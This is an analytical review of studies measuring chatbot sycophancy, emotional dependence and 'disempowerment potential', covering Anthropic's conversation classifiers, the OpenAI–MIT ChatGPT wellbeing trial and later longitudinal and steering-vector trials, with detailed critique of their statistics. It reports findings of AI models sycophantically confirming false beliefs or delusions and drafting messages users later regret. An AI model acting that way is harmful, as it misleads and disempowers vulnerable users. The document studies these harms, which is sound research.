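Anthropic's published rates mostly count conversations. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) draws on a sample of about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts in April 2025. Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku to remove conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as blog posts or stories, and then to find six kinds of "affective" conversation: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay, and sexual roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, most of them advice and coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

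The prompts are public, and the one that filters out content-creation conversations lists cover letters as an example. Marta's conversation was mostly about a cover letter, so this prompt would probably have removed it at the start, along with her remark about preferring the chatbot to her sister.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people labelled 100 conversations, and Claude agreed with them 94% of the time on content creation and 84% on the type of conversation. This agreement is reasonable for categories that the human raters also found hard to separate. But 100 conversations are too few to show whether Claude mistakes one ordinary chat in 1,000 for companionship, an error rate that matters when the category makes up less than 0.5% of conversations.

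Anthropic also found that users averaged no more than 1.15 conversations each in any category, and concluded that a few heavy users weren't driving the results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the sample was a small fraction of all traffic, even someone who talked to Claude every night would appear in it only once or twice.

The study found that users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic notes that this may partly be because people tend to describe the problem first. It did not follow users over time, which it says makes emotional dependence difficult to study. The figure of less than 0.5% therefore describes how people use Claude, not how often they are harmed.

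### Measuring disempowerment potential

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something closer to harm. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgements are not authentically their own, or actions conflict with their values. Marta's quarrel with her sister could involve all three. Having heard only Marta's side, Claude might convince her that her sister is manipulative. It might tell her that protecting herself matters more than family, when she has always believed the opposite. Or it might write a message breaking off contact, which she sends and regrets.

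Losing a skill or deferring to an expert doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, and conversations rarely reveal a person's deeper values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, which they explain by comparison with a doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health, and so has the potential to override a patient's wishes, even if the doctor never does.

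Their pipeline had four stages. First, Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, removing those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233. Second, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of distortion and for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. When it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Third, it described the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Fourth, the researchers used Clio's methods to group and summarise the descriptions.

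Anthropic's own summary of the study gives approximate rates, converted here to percentages of all conversations:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1.7% | 0.41% | 0.076% |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1.4% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Action distortion potential | 2.1% | 0.88% | 0.017% |
| Vulnerability | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Attachment | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
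| Reliance and dependency | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Authority projection | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Mild reality distortion potential can mean that Claude let a small factual error pass, while severe potential includes confirming a delusion. The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with the user's existing beliefs, and fabrication was rarer. In the typical case of action distortion potential, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user appeared to send it unchanged.

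The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (a chart on Anthropic's website puts it at about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software accounted for about 40% of conversations, so a rise in that share could lower Claude's overall rate even if Claude treated people asking about relationships no better. Rates within each subject are therefore more useful than the overall rate for judging a model.

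### How far to trust the 0.076%

One person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the scales measure something a human reader would recognise, but weak evidence for a rate of 0.076%, because a conversation that the human rated moderate and Claude rated severe counts as within one level. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, so if Claude rated one moderate case in ten as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the reported severe rate.

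Screening removes most of the conversations that could produce false alarms. Even so, 0.076% of the full sample is only about 1,140 conversations, and wrongly rating 1% of the 110,233 that remained after screening as severe would produce nearly as many. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate. But in a separate test, the screener wrongly removed about 12% of moderate or severe cases, which would make the published rates somewhat too low.

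The authority projection row probably has a classification problem. Severe cases outnumber moderate ones, which is odd for a graded trait. The second most common pattern the researchers found in the clusters was users making the AI call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the scale was meant to detect.

Sharma and colleagues say their method doesn't give high-precision estimates. Their error bars are narrow because the sample is large, and they cover only random variation in which conversations were sampled. As an illustration, the study calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This requires the further assumption that the chatbot's users and model resemble Claude's.

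### Potential and actual harm

Signs of actual reality distortion, such as acting on a false belief Claude had supported, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in ten of those with moderate or severe potential for it. Signs of actual action distortion, such as regretting a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for it. The classifiers found no actual value judgement distortion.

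Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude. People who have adopted a false belief may not know that anything is wrong, and most of those in the study kept believing. But the researchers had only a handful of positive examples for refining these classifiers, so false positives could make the figures too high. The signs can also be ambiguous. For example, a woman may write that Claude has opened her eyes and that she is leaving her husband. She may be right to leave, but the classifier has to label the conversation using only her account of the marriage.

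### The rising trend

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

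The new models may have contributed to the rise, but it continued over several months, and a change caused only by a release should appear at once. A shift towards riskier subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Signs of vulnerability also increased. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

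Better models could even produce the trend by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are worrying and 400 are complaints about faulty code. A year later the code is better and there are only 100 such complaints. There are still 50 worrying conversations, but the total has fallen to 700, so their share has risen from 5% to 7.1%.

This uncertainty matters because Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one model generation to the next. If disempowerment potential really rose at the same time, monitoring would have found a problem that the sycophancy measure missed. A developer could remove much of the doubt by running the same classifier on a random sample of ordinary traffic every month and keeping only the counts. The results would no longer depend on who chose to press a button, though they would still reflect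 changes in who used Claude and how much they confided.

### Rates published in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, of which 6% sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those guidance conversations, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Most of the gap between the 25% and OpenAI's 0.15% comes from the denominator. Relationship questions were 12% of guidance conversations, so sycophantic answers to them made up only about 0.2% of the whole sample.

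Narrowing the denominator also makes the measurement more reliable. The hypothetical classifier's flags, which were right 21% of the time at a prevalence of 0.15%, would be right 98% of the time at a prevalence of 25%. However, filtering for unique users hides repeated use, because someone who asks Claude about the same relationship every night counts the same as someone who asks once. Anthropic also built training scenarios from the patterns it found, so sycophancy in relationship advice is no longer a fully held-out test for its later models.

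OpenAI's 2026 figures are for the chatbot's replies. Williams and colleagues report that 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in production traffic broke the company's emotional-reliance policy, compared with 12.6 for GPT-5.2. By the sample-size formula, about 94,000 replies per model would be enough to detect a difference this large. Sheahan and Carroll put OpenAI's samples at roughly 200,000 conversations per model or more, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The change in model may not fully explain it either, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next.

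The rate of 32.1 per 100,000, or 0.032%, is almost identical to the 0.03% of messages that showed signs of attachment in October 2025, but this is a coincidence. The older figure counts messages with signs of attachment, while the newer one counts replies that break a rule. A chatbot can break that rule by promising to be someone's only friend, even if the person has shown no attachment. The newer figure also covers only OpenAI's "Thinking" models and users who let the company use their data. It can rise because the model answers attached users worse or because more attached users are talking to it, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

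## The OpenAI–MIT study of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to find out what happens to the people who have flagged conversations, which even an accurate count of those conversations doesn't show. They published two linked studies in March 2025. In the first, OpenAI ran classifiers on ChatGPT's production traffic and surveyed some of the users. In the second, the two organisations gave people different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks and tracked their wellbeing. Phang and colleagues report on both studies, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second in more detail. Both papers have authors from both organisations.

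### Power users and controls

The platform study covered Advanced Voice Mode because OpenAI expected live speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. Starting in late 2024, the researchers ranked the mode's users each day by how many voice messages they sent. Anyone who reached the top 1,000 on any day counted as a "power user" until the study ended. The controls were a random sample of the mode's users. The researchers then used EmoClassifiersV1, the set of 25 yes-or-no prompts, to label all of the power users' voice conversations and a random sample of the controls' voice conversations.

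OpenAI made roughly 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, or about a dozen per conversation. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary OpenAI wrote with MIT, refers to nearly 40 million "interactions", which presumably means classifications rather than conversations.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and they triggered some, including those for pet names and for the chatbot making demands, more than twice as often. Power users differed even more from one another. OpenAI examined about 6,000 people closely, and for most signs the typical person triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. The rate rose steeply in the top tenth, and a few people triggered the classifier in more than half of their conversations.

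An average can hide a pattern like this. Suppose 2% of users show signs of attachment in half their conversations, and everyone else does in 0.5% of theirs. The average is 1.5%. If a new model raised the attached users' rate from half to three-quarters of their conversations, the average would rise only to 2.0%. A developer could easily attribute that to noise or to a change in who was using the product, so monitoring has to report the top of the distribution separately.

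### The pop-up survey

In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on ChatGPT's website invited both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from controls and 1,743 from power users. For ten questions, people rated their agreement with a statement, such as that they considered ChatGPT a friend or would be upset to lose access to it for a while. For the last question, they said whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people.

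The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though only a minority of each group held these views. Power users also expected slightly more distress if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed.

The pop-up survey was optional, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. For example, if 10% of users regarded ChatGPT as a friend, and 6% of them filled in the survey compared with 2% of everyone else, they would make up a quarter of the replies. The bias could also run the other way if people who feel uneasy about their attachment close the pop-up. Collecting more replies wouldn't fix this, because the same kinds of people would keep answering. Comparing power users with controls removes the bias only if willingness to answer skews the replies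 in the same way in both groups.

The survey also appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so anyone who never opened ChatGPT in a browser couldn't reply. OpenAI was unusually well placed to check for both problems, because it had classifier labels for people who ignored the survey as well as for those who answered. If the two groups had similar labels, the survey would be more believable. Phang and colleagues warn about selection bias but don't report this comparison.

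The researchers compared survey answers with conversation labels for about 400 respondents who spoke mostly English to ChatGPT. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations flagged by the top-level classifiers, and more flagged for affection, for seeking support and for treating the chatbot as human. This is useful evidence that the labels reflect something about the person as well as the wording of a message. It doesn't show harm, though, because a person can consider a chatbot a friend without being harmed by it.

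### Three months of heavy use

OpenAI followed the power users for three months. For those who used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, about half the group, it published the trend in each person's daily share of flagged conversations. The share stayed flat or fell for most of them and rose for a small number.

People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, which probably makes these results look better than they should. Some of them talked to ChatGPT for hours every day, but others may have had one bad week, perhaps after a breakup, and would have gone back to normal whatever the chatbot did. Their slopes would point downwards because OpenAI started measuring at a peak. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that enrolling people this way may bias the results. It also means the study missed the period when people first became heavy users, which is when an attachment is most likely to form.

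### The trial

People choose how they use ChatGPT on the platform, which makes causes hard to identify. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. Voice might draw people into emotional talk, or people who want emotional talk might choose voice. In the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, voice users did not show clearly more emotional signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to pick voice mode. Without the trial, a developer could have wrongly concluded that voice mode caused the difference.

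The researchers recruited 2,539 adults in the United States through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, and 981 finished the study. Those who finished received $100. Each participant got a new ChatGPT account and was told to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to ordinary text or one of two voice modes. They gave the model an extra paragraph of instructions for each voice mode. The "engaging" voice was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express feelings and reflect the user's emotions, while the "neutral" voice was to be formal, efficient and distant.

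The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of three tasks. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory. Others received an impersonal one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. The three modes and three tasks made nine groups, which averaged 109 people each at the end. The researchers registered their two main questions, about the effects of mode and task, before the trial began.

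### The four questionnaires

The main outcomes were scores on four questionnaires. The table's examples for emotional dependence and problematic use are from versions that Milton, Ajmani and colleagues gave to young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026).

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Range | Example | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 (UCLA Loneliness Scale) | Loneliness | 1–4 | "I lack companionship" | Before the trial |
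| LSNS-6 (Lubben Social Network Scale) | Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | Number of relatives seen or heard from at least once a month | Before the trial |
| ADS-9 (Affective Dependence Scale) | Emotional dependence | 1–5 | Always needing the chatbot to be available | End of week one |
| PCUS (Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale) | Problematic use | 1–5 | Becoming fully absorbed when using the chatbot | End of week one |

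A person's score on each scale is the average of their answers, with some answers reversed so that a higher number means the same thing on every question. A high score is good on the LSNS-6 and bad on the other three scales. Changing the answer to one of the eight ULS-8 loneliness questions by one step, such as from "sometimes" to "often", changes the score by 0.125.

The LSNS-6 is a coarse measure for a four-week trial because it counts people and can miss a decline in how often a participant sees them. If a participant kept cancelling weekly visits with her sister but still phoned her once a month, the sister would count as before. Fang and colleagues also used only five of the nine ADS-9 questions, so their scores can't be compared directly with scores from the full scale.

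### Average change and time spent

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks than at the start, but they also socialised less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and less social than lighter users. Average loneliness can fall even when heavier use goes with a worse outcome, for example if loneliness falls slightly among many light users and rises among a few heavy ones.

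Phang and colleagues report a modest correlation of −0.217 between time spent using ChatGPT and change in socialising, so differences in time account for about 5% of the variation in that change. If you picked two participants at random, the heavier user would have the less favourable change in socialising about 57% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions. With 981 participants, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the correlation is too weak to predict how a particular person would fare.

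The changes were concentrated among the heaviest users. When the researchers divided participants into ten equal groups by time spent using ChatGPT, the top groups showed statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in emotional dependence and problematic use. Each group had only about 98 people, so these estimates are much less precise than those for the whole trial. The heaviest users also had more conversations with signs of emotion, as did heavy users on the platform.

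The researchers estimated usage time from the gaps between messages. They counted the full gap if the next message came within a minute and 15 seconds otherwise, so three minutes spent typing a message counted as 15 seconds. When they checked the estimates against voice recordings, the estimates tracked the true length but tended to be too low. Random error in the estimates usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But the error probably differs between typing and speaking, so comparisons between text and voice users "with the same usage time" are not very reliable.

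### The effects of voice and topic

In March 2025 the researchers also reported effects of the conditions they had assigned. According to OpenAI's summary, voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse wellbeing when they used it for long periods each day. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence, and impersonal ones with more dependence, especially among heavy users.

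The researchers dropped these findings in the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The paper's main finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice protects against loneliness, or that impersonal conversations lead to dependence, is relying on the dropped results.

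There was already a sign of the problem in the March paper, where one regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. The second number should be slightly smaller than the first. Five times 981 is 4,905, so the regression probably used five rows of data per person and treated them as if they came from different people. Asking one person the same question five times gives much less information than asking five people. In the extreme case, where all five rows are identical, the standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A difference of one true standard error, which often occurs by chance, would then look like 2.2 standard errors and pass the usual threshold of 1.96. Another analysis in the paper used a mixed model, which is designed to account for the similarity between one person's answers, and found no significant effects of the conditions.

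The correlation of −0.217 doesn't depend on that regression. With one value per person, it is about seven standard errors from zero.

A second weakness of the March results is that they compared people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. This could bias the comparison because the assigned condition could itself affect how long people talked. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task. Suppose the engaging voice keeps ordinary people talking for 20 minutes a day, while only very lonely people talk to the neutral voice for that long. Comparing 20-minute users would then make the engaging voice seem to reduce loneliness, even if it had no effect. Comparing everyone assigned to each condition, whatever their usage, avoids this problem.

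### What the null result can rule out

The absence of a significant effect doesn't show that a chatbot's personality is harmless. A rule of thumb for comparing averages is n = 16 / d², where n is the number of people per group and d is the difference, in standard deviations, that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting. Each mode had about 327 people, which gives a d of about 0.22. Adjusting for people's starting scores would let the trial detect smaller differences, but it would probably still miss small effects.

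Harm to a minority would be even harder to detect. If the engaging voice raised dependence by a full standard deviation in 3% of people and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.03 standard deviations, which would take about 18,000 people per group to detect. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group in the platform data, so a personality could realistically cause harm this way, and a trial of 981 people couldn't rule it out.

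Still, the trial's engaging voice produced more emotional signs in ChatGPT's replies than the neutral voice did, but users didn't clearly show more of them in return, and the questionnaires detected no difference. Text produced more such signs in the replies than either voice. A pre-release test that grades replies might therefore give these versions quite different scores, even though their average effects on people over a month were too similar to measure. A developer could also reduce the emotional signs in its chatbot's replies by editing a paragraph of instructions, without making users any better off. Changing the questionnaire scores would be much harder, because they depend on people's lives outside the conversation.

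The classifiers' labels only partly matched the questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier or less social at the start showed more emotional signs in their conversations, but those with high initial scores for emotional dependence or problematic use did not. Either the classifiers miss a kind of dependence that the questionnaires detect, or the two measure different things.

### Time spent was not randomised

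The researchers randomised the mode, the task and which of two voices people heard, but not how long people talked to ChatGPT beyond the daily five minutes. The trial's best-supported finding, that heavy users fared worse, is therefore a correlation.

How much participants socialised at the start of the study can't explain the result. Those who socialised less at the start did spend more time with ChatGPT, but the correlation was only −0.09. They also tended to become slightly more social during the study (a correlation of −0.069 between starting level and change), which would make heavy users look better. Adjusting for starting level by the standard formula barely changes the correlation between time with ChatGPT and socialising, from −0.217 to about −0.22.

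Events during the study might explain both high chatbot use and a fall in social contact. Suppose Marta had joined the trial and fallen out with her sister in the second week. She might have seen less of her family and, with more empty evenings, talked to ChatGPT more. The quarrel would then have caused both changes. Alternatively, the evening conversations might have made it easier to cancel plans, and the cancellations might have led to the quarrel. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with one questionnaire at the beginning and another at the end. To isolate the effect of time spent using the chatbot, they would have to assign some people to use it more and others less.

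The revised paper also associates greater trust in the chatbot and greater social attraction to it with more emotional dependence and problematic use, and the same caution applies. Trust may lead to dependence, or people may come to trust a chatbot they already depend on.

Phang and colleagues also caution about regression to the mean. On all four questionnaires, high starting scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise. Some of this happens with any imperfect measurement, because an unusually high score is partly due to chance and the next one is likely to be lower. In March, the researchers reported that people who began with high emotional dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Regression to the mean should affect both groups alike, so it doesn't explain that difference. But because of it, improvement among the most dependent users isn't by itself evidence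 that a chatbot helped them.

### Dropout, late baselines and the missing comparison

Only 39% of the people recruited are in the results. To count as having finished, participants had to complete all the main surveys, never miss the daily survey for more than three days in a row, and have at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. Many of the others may have tired of taking part every day, but the results would also leave out anyone who quit because the conversations were upsetting or becoming a habit. For example, if dependence rose in 5% of those who finished and 15% of those who didn't, it would have risen in 11% of everyone recruited, more than twice the rate in the results.

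Dropout can also undo some of the benefit of randomisation. People in the voice groups could still type to ChatGPT, and anyone who disliked speaking and mostly typed would fail the requirement of ten voice conversations. People in the text groups couldn't switch to Advanced Voice Mode, so they couldn't fail this way. The voice users who remained may therefore have been unusually comfortable speaking to a machine.

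The late baselines for dependence and problematic use create a different problem. A quarter of the trial had passed before the researchers measured them, though it makes some sense to let people use a chatbot before asking whether they need it. Suppose a participant's dependence score would have been 1.2 before the trial, reached 1.6 after a week and ended at 1.5. The trial would record a fall of 0.1, although dependence had risen by 0.3. The opposite error could occur if people used the chatbot cautiously at first and their scores dipped. The researchers measured loneliness and socialising before the trial, so those results don't have this problem.

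All participants used ChatGPT, so the average fall in loneliness can't be credited to it. Loneliness could also have fallen because of the season, the daily routine of taking part, filling in the same questionnaire again, or being prompted each day to think about one's feelings, which a diary can also do. Phang and colleagues say they would include a group without a chatbot if they ran the study again. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had such a group, who played word games, and found no significant difference in loneliness between the groups.

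The trial may also have understated the effects of ordinary use. People who become attached to a chatbot generally choose to talk to it, about topics they care about and in a voice they like, whereas the trial assigned many participants a topic and a mode. Twenty-eight days may also be too short for a friendship to weaken or a habit to become hard to break.

### Do the questionnaires measure dependence?

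Researchers have long measured loneliness and social contact, but they disagree about what a dependence score for a chatbot means. Both dependence scales in the trial adapt older ideas. The Affective Dependence Scale grew out of research on relationships, and its criteria include intense longing for a partner and loss of autonomy. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale uses symptoms of addiction: preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and use of the product to change one's mood.

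Milton and colleagues cite a warning from Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) that borrowing clinical ideas in this way can make ordinary behaviour look like a disorder. The mood criterion illustrates this risk. People listen to music, go running and call family to feel better, and nobody would call these symptoms without some sign that the person had lost control or was neglecting other things. A scale that averages its answers can't require such a sign, because several mild yeses can produce the same score as one serious one.

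Milton and colleagues also found the opposite problem, which is that the scales may miss people who consider themselves dependent. In the summer of 2025 they surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Participants explained in their own words what dependence on AI meant, said whether they felt dependent, and answered questions from several existing scales, including the two from the trial. Seventy-four said they were dependent, yet their overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their median response to the statement that they were emotionally dependent on AI chatbots was 1 out of 5, the same as the other participants'.

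The young adults' own accounts were mostly about work, study and decisions. They described turning to a chatbot before trying to think, using it for everything, and handing over tasks they felt they ought to do themselves. A programmer who had moved from writing code to reviewing it noticed their coding skills fading. Others said they could no longer start a project or make a decision without consulting a chatbot. Milton and colleagues conclude that current measures do not match how young adults experience dependence.

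Low scores for *emotional* dependence may have been correct, though, because only five of the 74 used chatbots for company or similar reasons. The ADS-9 wasn't designed to detect other problems, such as a student being unable to write an essay without ChatGPT. The scales also put people in roughly the right order. Answers to four emotional-dependence questions had correlations of between 0.39 and 0.50 with how dependent people said they were. When asked about becoming fully absorbed while using a chatbot, the dependent group had a median answer of 3 on a four-point scale, compared with 1 for everyone else. These figures somewhat overstate how well the scales work, because they cover only the questions that distinguished the two groups most clearly.

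A person's own judgment is also an imperfect standard, since people can worry about a harmless habit or deny a serious one. The research behind the Affective Dependence Scale lists self-deception as a sign of dependence, so dependent people may not answer its self-report questionnaire accurately. Milton and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also asking participants about people they knew. Some described friends who had begun to neglect their relationships, which the friends themselves might not have reported.

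The disagreement affects how much each of the trial's results can show. The association between heavy use and problematic use is partly built into the questions, since someone who spends hours with ChatGPT is more likely to report being absorbed in it. The fall in socialising among heavy users is better evidence of harm because the LSNS-6 doesn't mention chatbots. On emotional dependence, the trial supports the claim that heavy users expressed more need for the chatbot over time, but it doesn't show how many people were clinically dependent.

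Time spent may also be the wrong measure of use. In Milton and colleagues' study, the dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more. Session length didn't distinguish the groups. A developer that monitors only total hours could overlook someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance 20 times a day, for a minute each time.

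Emotional reliance, in the sense of a chatbot crowding out the rest of a person's life, requires that the same person become more dependent on the chatbot and have less contact with other people. Among the trial's heaviest users, average dependence rose and average social contact fell, but the people who became more dependent may not have been the ones whose social contact fell. The researchers already have the data to count the participants who changed in both ways, and that count would come closer to measuring emotional reliance than either average does.

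## Following users for longer and finding causes

Heavier users in the OpenAI–MIT trial ended up lonelier, but Fang and colleagues did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. All three could be true of the same person. A developer needs to know how much each contributes, because redesigning the chatbot helps only if the chatbot is part of the cause.

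Researchers have surveyed the same people repeatedly, randomly assigned people to different chatbots or to none, and studied what happens when a company suddenly changes its product.

### A year of surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study had 2,149 participants in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, who could answer up to four surveys. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for company or for advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. At each survey, 26–30% reported some social use.

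People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to report more social chatbot use at the next, four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to report more isolation at the following survey. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. That is plausible, but the harmful effect appeared on a single question and not on the more thorough measure, in analyses that Folk and Dunn call exploratory. The effects in both directions are also small, as Folk said in an interview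 that the Romanian newspaper Adevărul quotes in *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*.

Only 979 people, or 46%, answered all four surveys, so dropout could bias these results as it could those of the OpenAI–MIT trial.

### Separating change from lasting differences

Suppose Ruth is lonely all year and talks to a chatbot every day, while Tom is rarely lonely and never uses one. In a simple comparison, heavy use in January predicts loneliness in May, although nothing about either of them has changed. A common remedy is a cross-lagged panel model with a separate average for each person. It describes each survey answer as a departure from that person's own average, after removing any shift that affected everyone, and then fits two equations:

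loneliness now = a × loneliness before + b × use before + error

use now = c × use before + d × loneliness before + error

The coefficient b measures whether someone who used a chatbot more than usual at one survey was lonelier than usual at the next, given how lonely they already were. The coefficient d measures whether greater loneliness than usual was followed by greater use, given earlier use, and a and c account for moods and habits that last from one survey to the next. Ruth and Tom provide no evidence for b or d because neither differs from their own average at any survey. If Ruth's use rose in May and her loneliness rose in September, she would add to the evidence for b.

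Such a model removes the effect of whatever is constant about a person, such as shyness or a solitary job, but not of things that change. A man whose marriage is slowly failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March, separate in June and report loneliness in July. His chatbot use came before his loneliness, but the failing marriage caused both. Folk and Dunn partly addressed this by asking about major events such as breakups, moves and becoming a parent. These events weren't followed by more chatbot use, which is evidence against the simplest version of the life-event explanation. Their list would still miss a marriage that is failing but hasn't ended, or a quarrel like the one between Marta and her sister.

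The results also depend on the time between surveys. If a week of heavy use makes people lonely for a few days, surveys four months apart will mostly miss the effect.

Old social media posts can supply a longer record than surveys. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users who engaged with AI companions with users who did not but had seemed about equally likely to, and measured how each group's language changed. Suppose signs of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of posts among companion users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two rises, or two percentage points. In the actual study, companion users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but they also showed more signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts. These results depend on how well the users were matched, and two people with similar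 posting histories may differ in ways they never wrote about.

### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Random assignment deals with this problem because a random draw is unrelated to the state of anyone's marriage. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used random assignment to study a chatbot's warmth. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion, claiming to have had experiences and disclosing things about itself. While the model Llama-3.1-70B wrote its replies, they added λ times this vector to its internal numbers. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was intensely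 sociable.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. 89% finished. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to four points. This is direct evidence of the weakness in preference training described earlier, because raters who compare answers only once do so when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing.

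Attachment, by contrast, was higher among users of the relationship-seeking versions. Averaged over the month, they reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points) and a stronger sense that the chatbot understood them (by 10 points). They also became more interested in future AI companionship. But the estimated effect on their emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect on loneliness and social contact combined was also close to zero. The OpenAI–MIT trial would probably have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, but Kirk and colleagues' trial can rule one out for average emotional health over four weeks.

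Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern associated with addiction. This is not the share who became dependent, because the method sorted everyone into one of four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, so quite small changes could put someone in this group. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, 28% would have shown the pattern by chance. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations also covered emotional topics instead of policy, there was about one more for every 11 people.

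To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did, and they had reported much more sadness when conversations ended than those who didn't. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, sometimes feeling worse afterwards, so saying goodbye doesn't reflect attachment alone.

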